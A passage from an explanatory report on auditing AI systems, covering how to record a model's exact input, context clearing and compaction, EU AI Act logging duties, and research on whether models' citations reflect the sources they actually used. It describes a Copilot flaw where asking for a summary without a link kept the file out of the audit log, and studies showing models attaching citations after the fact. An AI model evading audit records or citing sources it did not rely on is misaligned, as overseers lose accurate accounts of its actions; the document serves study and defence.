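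| … | … | … | … |
| user-question | 77c4… | 912,480 | 912,495 |

The identifier shows where the text came from, and the hash shows which version it was. The token positions let an auditor match influence scores to sources. If an attribution method gives a high score to tokens 21,400 to 21,460, the auditor can look them up in the table and see that they came from the amendment. The record should cover everything in the window, including tool results, the model's notes from earlier sessions and any summaries of older text. The entry for each summary should also point to the text it replaced.

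Token positions depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 3.4 million characters for one of its models and 2.5 million for a newer one. The same text would take up about a third more tokens in the newer model, so a record that gives token positions has to name the tokenizer or give character positions as well.

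The input record also needs a column for the short label, such as "in-3", that developers often give each document for the model to cite. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to reconstruct what a simulated banking agent had done from its saved logs. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking such labels to actual records, which the researchers withheld. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, still named a source in 26 cases and was right in 22, but an investigator could not have told the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

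Storing a long prompt costs far less than running it. At Google's ratio of four characters per token, a million tokens of English is about 4 MB of plain text, or somewhat less by Anthropic's figures. If storage costs ten cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that text for a year costs about half a cent, compared with $8 to run the prompt once on Claude Fable 5.2.

If a company asks 10,000 questions a day about the same million tokens, saving the full input every time would add 40 GB a day. But the documents are the same in every prompt, so the operator can store each version once, under its hash, and have each record point to it. With 500 documents and about 80 bytes per row, the table takes 40 KB, and all the questions can share one copy of the part that doesn't change. If each question needs 2 KB for its own text, the settings and a pointer to the table, the day's records take about 20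 MB, plus 4 MB once for the documents.

Agents benefit even more, because every turn sends the whole history again. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per turn reaches a million tokens after 200 turns, and its inputs over those turns add up to about 100 million tokens, or 400 MB. Storing each piece of text once reduces that to 4 MB, plus a short list for each turn of what was in the window.

The operator has to keep the copies as well as the hashes, which creates a risk because a complete record gathers contracts, emails and personnel files in one place. That record needs its own access controls and deletion rules. Storing each document once helps a little, because there is only one archived copy to delete, but after that nobody can rebuild the prompts that contained the document.

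An input record would address several of the complaints about the context window. It gives the window's contents a lasting identifier, marks the source of every token and shows when a document left. A million tokens would still be too many to read, and under the labelling rule a single restricted file would still restrict every answer. The loss of exposure records is therefore avoidable with little effort, but the short candidate set is still lost unless software can narrow the list down afterwards.

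### Where the views part

Both sides can agree that exposure isn't influence and that a good record is better than a poor one. They differ on four questions that evidence could help settle:

- Can auditors recover the input? The argument from better records assumes that operators will save long prompts and that providers will let them see everything in the window. What deployed systems actually keep may fall well short of the design above.
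- Are citations trustworthy? If models reliably named the sources they used, an auditor could start from the citations and the length of the input would matter much less. If models often write an answer first and then attach a source that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization, citations are no substitute for a short list.
- Is measuring influence affordable? Testing five passages one at a time takes five extra runs. Testing 10,000 takes 10,000, each on a very long input, unless there is a way to test many passages together.
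- Are the resulting scores reliable? A method could be cheap enough to use on a million tokens and still point to the wrong document, for instance when two sources say the same thing and removing either one changes nothing.

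## Whether the model's exact input can be recovered afterwards

Tracing what influenced a model starts with the text it received. An auditor can look for that text in a retrieval log or an input record, but software writes both, and that software can fail.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that finds and summarises the files a company keeps in Microsoft's cloud. When it reads a file for someone, the company's audit log should name the file. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes left the file out. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains that he discovered this by accident while producing log entries to test a product.

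Korman then found a way to cause the failure on purpose. The log recorded the access when he asked Copilot to summarize a file, but if he also asked it not to link to the file, he still got the summary and the log didn't record the file. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without the log showing which ones.

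| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, describes the problem at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the problem independently and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft changes the status of his report to "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman finds that Copilot's behaviour has already changed |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will follow on 17 August |
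| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it has no plans to disclose the problem |
| 17 August | Planned date of the full fix |
| 19 August | Korman's account appears |

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability. It first told Korman that it issues these only when customers must act to stay protected. When he pointed to its published policy, it said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". As heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) points out, companies that used Copilot must now assume that their logs may have been wrong for months, but Microsoft did not tell them this.

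The accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman and heise online describe an empty log or log entry, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry without the file's name. Either way, an auditor could not have learned which file Copilot had read.

None of these accounts gives a technical cause. Copilot may have built its log entries from the links in its answer rather than from the files it had opened, which would explain why removing the link removed the record. But Korman observed only that changing the request changed the log. When it didn't need a link, Copilot might instead have reached the file by a different route that the developers had never connected to the log.

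After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros repeated the test, asking Copilot to find a recent document and summarise it without a link or reference. The audit record now listed the files Copilot had consulted. This is some independent evidence that the fix works, but it is only one test, and the fix does not restore the entries that were already missing.

Copilot searches for files and reads a few of them, so its log should have given auditors a short list of what it read, which is what makes retrieval attractive to them. The list was missing entries, and auditors could not have discovered this from the log alone, because a file that was read but not logged looks the same as a file that was never read. An operator can find such gaps by taking a known action, such as asking for a particular file, and checking whether the log records it.

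Checking the logs once isn't enough, because gaps can return. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a separate problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log certain administrative actions, including some that concerned the agents' own logging. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again sometimes missing from the log.

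### Text that leaves the window

One input record is enough to preserve a single long prompt. Long sessions are harder, because the input changes at every step and the software keeps removing text to make room. Four common practices affect the record:

| Practice | What the model reads instead of the original | What the operator has to save |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results | A placeholder | The full history, with the settings and the number of cleared results for each turn |
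| Compaction | A summary or an encrypted item | The history from before the compaction, and the item itself |
| Memory files | Notes that the model wrote earlier | Every version of the notes |
| Sub-agents | A report to the lead agent | Each sub-agent's own record, with a link to its report |

Clearing is the simplest of these. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results, such as file contents or search results, with placeholders and keeps the three most recent. By default, it starts when a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The clearing happens on Anthropic's servers, after the customer's software has sent the full history and before the model reads it. The customer therefore has the complete conversation, but the model read a shorter version.

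Suppose an agent has read eleven files, one per tool call, and the customer's history contains all eleven. Anthropic's response includes the number of tool results cleared (eight) and tokens cleared (50,000), but not the file names. Since clearing starts with the oldest results, an auditor can work out that the model's last input contained only files nine to eleven in full. The auditor needs both the count and the settings for that turn, because a customer can exempt particular tools from clearing.

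An auditor without that information would consider eleven files as candidates for the last step instead of three. The other eight could still have influenced the step indirectly, through what the model wrote while it could read them.

Compaction removes more. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude summarises the earlier part of the conversation on Anthropic's servers, and from then on the model reads the summary instead. The customer can request the summary or set a token threshold that triggers it. With a threshold, later requests drop everything before the summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*.

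Anthropic also has a version that runs in the customer's own software. In an example from its documentation, an agent has analysed 52 files, and the conversation has grown to nearly 100,000 tokens. The summary that replaces it is 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long. It includes the agent's findings that the project has three deprecated dependencies (outdated software it relies on) and 67% test coverage, but not which files these findings came from. Under the standard instruction for writing the summary, the model should include important discoveries and relevant file paths, but it doesn't have to state which discovery came from which file. Anthropic says the feature is less suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details.

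The customer can also have a cheaper model write the summary. That model determines what the main model reads, so a full record has to name the summarizing model.

An auditor can at least read a summary like that one, but OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. OpenAI's example response contains the user's request for a landing page in plain text, followed by an encrypted string. According to earlier documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction kept user messages word for word and replaced the model's own messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. The current guide says only that the new window can include some retained items.

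Auditors often most need to see the tool results, because these contain the web pages and files that the agent read. Once the tool results are inside the encrypted item, the customer can no longer read the model's exact input. OpenAI presumably can, since its model has to use the item.

A customer who kept the history knows everything that could have gone into the compacted item, but not what was kept. The customer could delete one document from the history, compact the rest again and see whether the next output changes. But two compactions of the same history might differ, so a single comparison would be weak evidence.

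Outside evaluators can face the same limit. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can leave compaction to the model's provider. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the result as a "provider-specific representation" of the conversation.

Memory files spread the record of what influenced a model over time. As a conversation approaches the clearing threshold, Claude can receive an automatic warning to save important information, and it writes notes that it can look up later. Suppose an agent takes notes on a web page in January and acts on them in March. The March input contains the notes but not the page. If the agent rewrites the notes after acting on them, the wording it used is also lost unless the operator kept the old version.

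When a lead agent uses sub-agents, its input contains their reports but not the documents behind them, so the operator has to keep a record of each sub-agent's input too. Tracing a particular claim in a report to one of those documents is a separate problem.

These practices make the difference between long context and retrieval less clear. A long prompt sent once can be easier to recover than the input of an agent that searches forty times and clears its results along the way.

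### Who keeps the history

OpenAI offers customers two ways to continue a conversation. The customer's software can send the whole history with every request, in which case it has a copy of what it sent. Or it can send only the new message and the previous response's identifier, and OpenAI supplies the rest from its own storage. The second way is less work, but it leaves the record with OpenAI unless the customer saves each turn.

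Many customers don't want a provider to keep their documents. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's compaction is compatible with these terms if the customer turns off response storage. The customer's software then holds the encrypted item and sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store the conversation.

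Zero retention protects confidential text, but it also makes the customer's copy the only one. If the customer saved only the final answers, investigators cannot recover the prompts.

For other customers, the provider's copy lasts as long as the provider's terms allow. OpenAI's compaction guide and Anthropic's page on context editing explain how to manage a conversation, but neither gives a retention period. An operator relying on the provider's copy therefore needs a contract that sets a retention period longer than it usually takes to discover an incident.

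### One input, several records

Even when everyone keeps good logs, the model's full input may not be in any single log. When an agent is tested, the benchmark supplies the task, the agent software supplies the tools and further prompts, and the model provider may add a system prompt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw "can be non-trivial" when the boundaries between these parts blur. This is common, since some benchmarks come with their own agent software and some providers build tool handling into their interfaces.

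The same division exists outside tests. Suppose a search tool returns a web page of 20,000 tokens, the agent software passes only the first 5,000 to the model, and the provider clears those a few turns later. The tool's log contains the whole page, the agent software's log contains a quarter of it, and the provider's log for the final step contains a placeholder. All three logs are accurate, but only someone with all three can tell what the model read and when.

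A full record let Kirgis and colleagues find errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle customer requests under an airline's written policy. Language models reviewed the tasks using the full prompts, the agents' logs and the official answers, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. In nine of the faulty tasks, the official answer was inconsistent with the policy the agent had received, which nobody could have discovered without reading that policy. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average rate at which models succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

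Text that influences a model can also come from places people don't usually think of as sources, such as error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path with a folder called "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A record without the error messages would not have included this clue.

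Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as one step in preparing logs. That makes sense for comparing test scores, but someone investigating an incident should keep those runs, because an agent that crashed halfway through a task may already have sent a confidential file.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems that evaluate employees for promotion and some that identify people from biometric data. Ordinary office assistants and coding agents are usually not in this category. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and it may not be the company that supplies the underlying model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

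| Article | Duty | Does it require the input itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 12(1) and (2) | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime | No, only events |
| 12(3) | Systems for remote biometric identification must record the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and certain input data | Only input data for which the search led to a match |
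| 19 | Providers must keep the logs for at least six months | Only if the log contains it |
| 26(6) | Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months | Only if the log contains it |

According to the text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, logged events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, or to monitoring its operation. The traceability they give must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A log with the time, the user, the model version and the decision might satisfy this for a simple system. The wording leaves open whether the same log would be enough for an agent that acts on thousands of documents, and a regulator could argue that nobody can identify a risk without knowing which documents the agent read.

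A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, leans towards fuller records. It lists the identity, source and type of the input data among the usual contents of a log, along with the model's version and settings. Its example for a promotion system includes each candidate's profile. Identifying an input is less demanding than copying it, so a list of document versions might be enough for most systems. European technical standards for AI logging may settle how much detail a log needs, but they were still under development when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025.

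None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for promotions or biometric identification.
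- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
- 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

Other systems on the market before the first two dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

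The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may be too short. In the vendor dispute described earlier, the auditor noticed the outdated risk threshold six months after the purchase. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed could have lost the evidence that same week.

Articles 19 and 26 also cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer can't keep a readable copy of an encrypted context that it never received in readable form. The provider of the high-risk system may have better access, because it could ask for records of the input under the written agreement that the amended Article 25 requires it to have with the companies that supply its models and tools. That agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

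### The case against keeping everything

A more complete record of a model's input stores more private information, and long context makes this worse. On the earlier assumption that one passage in a thousand is off limits to the user, a full window would contain about ten such passages, whatever the question, while five retrieved passages would rarely include any. Saving the exact input of a long-context system therefore means storing documents such as personnel files and legal memos even when the user asked only about the returns policy.

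The AI Act doesn't override data protection law, so an operator can't use its logging duties to justify keeping personal data indefinitely. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, and the Council of the EU text states that the Act does not affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. AESIA advises operators to define a log's scope in advance so that they don't collect irrelevant information, and to delete records securely when the retention period ends.

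Records can also create work in a lawsuit. The law firm Redgrave warns, according to Office 365 IT Pros, that if logs show which files Copilot consulted for a user, the other side could demand those files as possibly relevant. With long context, the logs could list an entire collection, most of which had no bearing on the answer.

Removing names and other personal details before storage would reduce these risks, and Dubois and colleagues include this step when preparing logs. But redaction can remove the evidence an auditor needs. If a candidate's name or gender influenced a recommendation for promotion, a record without those details can't show it. AESIA's example keeps candidates' profiles because one purpose of the log is to reveal discriminatory patterns. Kirgis and colleagues suggest combining anonymisation with restricted access for independent evaluators. Restricting access preserves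 the text, but the operator must still protect a large store of private material.

An operator could also delete the full text after a limited period and keep the document identifiers, versions and hashes for longer. Those records would still be evidence of which documents the model was given, but nobody could use them to test whether the documents influenced the output unless copies of the documents survived elsewhere.

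## Whether citations show which sources the model used

Many systems tell the model to follow each statement with a bracketed number that points to a document in its input. Whether an auditor can rely on those numbers instead of searching the whole input depends on how the model chooses them.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as a link between a statement *s* and a document *a*. They call it faithful if it meets three conditions:

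- *a* was among the documents the model received.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

These conditions match exposure, support and influence. A citation that meets only the first two, like one to the encyclopedia entry in the Berlin example, is correct but unfaithful. Post-rationalization, where the model generates an answer before finding a source for it, can produce such citations.

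Most evaluations of citations check only whether the cited source supports the claim, often by having a second model judge whether the source's text implies it. A citation can pass this check whether or not the model used the source to produce the claim.

Some systems add citations only after writing the answer, by searching for documents that match the text. Wallat and colleagues describe these citations as unfaithful by design, since a document found afterwards can't have influenced the answer. Even if the search returns a document that was already in the input, that isn't evidence that the model used it. Readers can still use these citations to check facts, but an auditor looking for influence needs citations that the model writes as part of its answer, and even those may be unfaithful.

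### Planting words in another document

To find out how a model chooses its citations, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages of about 100 tokens each, with citations.
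2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase of two to four tokens states no fact, so the researchers reasoned that a model citing the altered document was matching words. The result depended on which document they altered:

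| Altered document | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages include only cases where the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Wallat and colleagues describe the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but they measured how often a misplaced phrase attracts a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

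### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with that comparison on four models. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The other three, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were search agents that different research groups had trained from it. The groups used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matched a reference answer. The study therefore also tested whether learning to answer correctly makes a model cite more faithfully.

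Each model received about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets (Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID) draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, uses other web pages. For each question, all four models worked from the same five passages and could not search for more. They had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence into another passage. In one case, the model had correctly written that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

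The control is the same input without the planted words. Subtracting it gives the attributable rate, the part of the result that the planted words caused:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the words restores the original input exactly. The models always chose their most probable next token, so they would also repeat their original answer, in which they had not cited that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the planted words account for the whole effect:

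| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the original model, this is about one cited sentence in seven on two of the Wikipedia datasets and one in 34 on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the lower rate came from RAGTruth's source pages, its longer answers or something else. A rate from one dataset may not hold for another.

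The control made the most difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 for its first sentence and passage 3 for its second. A researcher copies words from the first sentence into passage 3, reruns the model and finds that it cites passage 3 somewhere in the answer. The model also cited passage 3 before the researcher added the words, so the citation doesn't show that they had an effect.

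Counting citations anywhere in the answer, Khan and Bhuyan got these results for the original model:

| Dataset | Cited with the words planted | Cited without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 | −16 |
| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 (79%) | 123 of 123 | −21 |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 (82%) | 61 of 61 | −18 |
| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 (90%) | 623 of 623 | −10 |

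The rates of 79% to 90% are so high because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited. Without the control, these rates would suggest that the planted words nearly always mislead models. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, the attributable rates were 10.6% to 19.7%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, and its rate was the lowest of the four.

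Training agents to answer correctly did not detectably improve their citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch scored between 1.6 points below and 4.3 points above the original model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search scored below the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 points. The lack of improvement may be due to the reward, which depends on the answer and does not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage.

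The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. An improvement of that size would have halved the rate on Natural Questions or HAGRID. The study could easily have missed a smaller one, such as a drop from 14% to 11%. The results also come from agents that were trained to search but could not do so in these tests.

### What the planted words change

In the Joker example, the altered passage is about the Joker and ends with the unfinished sentence "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage might count as following instructions rather than post-rationalizing. They did not check by hand how often each explanation applies.

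The test also gives little evidence about whether the citation in the first answer was faithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger, in which case it was. Or the model may have known the name from training and cited the passage because it matched. In both cases, the citation could move to the television episode once the words appeared in that passage.

The planting test is therefore better evidence of shallow matching than of what produced an answer. It doesn't set a minimum for the share of unfaithful citations, because a model that used its documents properly but chose its citations by matching words would often fail. A model that answered everything from its weights, then read the passages carefully to find one that truly supported each statement, would pass every time even though all its citations were unfaithful.

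A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues argue that if the citation is faithful, the model should then change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its own knowledge. Researchers can also use ablation, which means removing documents to see how the answer changes.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compared citations with ablation on the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A model with 3 billion parameters answered from ten documents and cited two. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential.

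The definition of "influential" produced much of this gap. Faizan and Alharthi normally set the threshold at the median score, so at least five of the ten documents would count. The model could cite no more than two, so at least three influential documents would always go uncited. They also counted a change in the answer's wording as influence, even if the meaning stayed the same. The comparison uses only one worked example, so it illustrates the method but is little evidence of how often citations and influence differ.

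### How one small model decides to cite

Researchers can also examine the computation that produces a citation. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using short questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact of the same form.

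After the model had written its answer, it could either start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and scored the effect:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term measures the preference for citing, either after the patch, in the run with the unrelated document, or in the run with the relevant one. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored that preference, and 0 means they had no effect.

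The first part of the process was a match between names. An early layer enriched the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, which affected its representation of "Uganda" in the question. Changing only the values at that second "Uganda" could restore or break the citation, although the text of the question was identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but none could produce a citation by itself.

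van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer ("Kampala") was not among the strongest causes of the citation, as it should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They could also control citations with little effect on the answers. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening other components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones with a small loss of accuracy.

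This evidence that citing can be partly separate from answering is more direct than the evidence from the planting test. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. The experiment also made name matching unusually effective, because the relevant document named the country in the question and the unrelated one didn't. With ten documents about Uganda, the model would have needed something other than the country's name to choose between them. The same components had some effect in a harder test with several documents per question, but even with those components amplified, the model cited exactly the right documents only 2.4% of the time.

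### Formatting and author labels

Larger models also respond to features of a document unrelated to its facts. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that searched the web and answered everyday questions. From its saved sessions, they took 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair both as plain paragraphs and as text with headings and lists, then had the model write its answer again for each version with everything else unchanged.

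The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations did not rise. For a question about passport rules, the model never cited the page when it was in plain paragraphs. When the same page had headings and lists, the model cited it three times in one run and four times in another that placed it in a different position. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, so the layout may not explain the whole effect.

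It is less clear whether formatting affects which sources the model cites at all. The chance that the model cited the page at least once rose by 4.5 points, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 10.4. An auditor should therefore be especially careful about treating the most-cited source as the most influential.

The agent cited 85% of the pages that came first in a search and 43% of those that came fifth, probably mostly because search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the positions of the two pages in each pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a separate check it made no difference.

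The choices about which pages to cite also varied by chance. When the researchers regenerated answers from identical inputs, 15% of decisions about whether to cite a page changed. An auditor who alters a document and sees a citation disappear therefore needs to run both versions several times before attributing the disappearance to the alteration.

A label can have a similar effect to formatting. In a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) told three older models whether a human or an AI had written each document. Only one document per question contained the answer. In one test, GPT-4 cited that document for 72.2% of the questions when it was labeled "Human" and the others "LLM", but for 65.0% when the labels were reversed. The share of correct answers fell much less, from 77.6% to 75.8%.

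All three models favoured documents with the human label, by 5 to 18 points depending on the model and the test. These citations may still be faithful, because a label might change which document a model relies on as well as which one it cites. Neither experiment measured reliance, but both show that a citation can depend on how a document looks or who supposedly wrote it, even when its facts are the same.

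### Citations in longer inputs

Errors in citations do more harm when the input is long, because an auditor can't check every passage by hand.

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of retrieval and long context on the same task. They generated ten collections of about 100 documents, with an average of 93,000 tokens per collection, and repeated certain facts across several documents. Models had to summarise the facts on a topic and, for each fact, cite every document that contained it.

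The citation score combines precision, the share of cited documents that are right, with recall, the share of the right documents that the model cited. Suppose a fact appears in documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95, and the summary cites 79 and 80. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/5, and the combined score, called F1, is:

2 × (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.29

Retrieval usually improved the citations, but the summaries then covered fewer of the facts. When given the whole collection, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20 out of 100 on a measure that combined coverage and citations. Laban and colleagues estimated that people would score 56.

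*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* has a more recent comparison, with 50 questions about scientific papers. In one condition, the model received 11 papers. In the other, it received the three paragraphs from the same 11 papers that best matched the question. Experts had marked the paragraphs that supported each answer, and the citation score is the F1 score against their choices. The answer scores cover only the 38 questions that the papers could answer:

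| Model | Citation score, 11 papers | Citation score, three paragraphs | Answer score, 11 papers | Answer score, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

All five models answered better with the longer input but cited better with the shorter one. Part of the difference in citations may come from the 12 unanswerable questions. Models with retrieved paragraphs refused to answer more of these, and a refusal without citations presumably earns full marks. But the gaps in citation scores range from 0.13 to 0.30, and the extra refusals could account for at most 0.10 for any model. The rest may arise simply because a model given only three paragraphs has far fewer wrong ones to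 cite.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 50 questions. The longer inputs were also short by current standards, at about 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens), which is less than 1% of a full context window.

The advantage of retrieval seems to depend on returning little text. In another test, each question required two to four facts from different news articles. When GPT-5 received about 58,000 tokens that were certain to include the right articles, it answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every line it needed for only 28%. With 200 retrieved passages (about 51,000 tokens), those figures were 76% and 22%. On the combined measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the retrieved passages (12% against 8%), and Gemini 3 Flash did worse (20% against 28%). The comparison is rough because the two conditions drew on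 different sets of articles.

With just four retrieved passages, GPT-5 scored 34% on the combined measure, even though the search had found all the necessary facts for only 14% of the questions. The measure excluded facts that the search had missed, so an answer could pass with incomplete evidence. An auditor comparing citation scores needs to know whether they account for these missing facts.

Strong models can still point to a single fact in a much longer text. When researchers hid a sentence about a character's diet in up to a million characters of fiction (about 250,000 tokens, or a quarter of a full window), Gemini 3 Flash named the right character and cited the right line every time. GPT-5 did so in 94% of cases at the greatest length. When the question required another step of inference, Gemini scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 81% at that length. The older o3-mini fell to 19% on the easier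 questions by 700,000 characters. Each length had only 16 cases, so one case changes a rate by about 6 points.

In these tests, incomplete citations can reflect what the model used more accurately than complete ones. In one version, the text said that a character was vegan and, elsewhere, that a dish called brandade contains fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first fact 65% of the time and the second only 21%. The scoring counts a missing citation to the second fact as a failure, but a model that already knew what brandade contains would not have needed that sentence.

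The researchers also tested models with false statements, such as that falafel contains minced lamb. A model can't get this from its general knowledge, so the expected answer should depend on the false sentence, although a lucky guess could also produce it. On average, models gave the expected answer in 69% of cases, but they both gave it and cited the right evidence in only 44%. In many of the cases where they gave the expected answer without citing the right evidence, they had probably still used the false sentence.

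Instructions about citations can raise scores without making the citations more faithful. When retrieved paragraphs came with the titles and abstracts of their papers, about 44% of the citations pointed to these. The experts had marked only paragraphs from the body, so these citations counted as wrong. The researchers then told models not to cite titles or abstracts but left them in the input, and the scores rose. A model that took its answer from an abstract now had to cite a different paragraph.

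Asking for citations can also change the answer. On the news questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% but lowered that of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 54%. An investigator who reruns an old prompt with a request for citations may therefore get citations for a different answer from the original.

### Exact quotations

Some citation features return the exact text of the cited passage, often with its position in the document. In a reliable design, the model gives only the position and ordinary software copies the text from the stored document, so the model can't invent a source or misquote one.

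If the model writes out the quotation itself, software has to compare it with the source. When Selvam and Ghosh used a second model to judge which web pages supported a fact, they accepted its judgment only if software confirmed that its quotation matched the saved page exactly.

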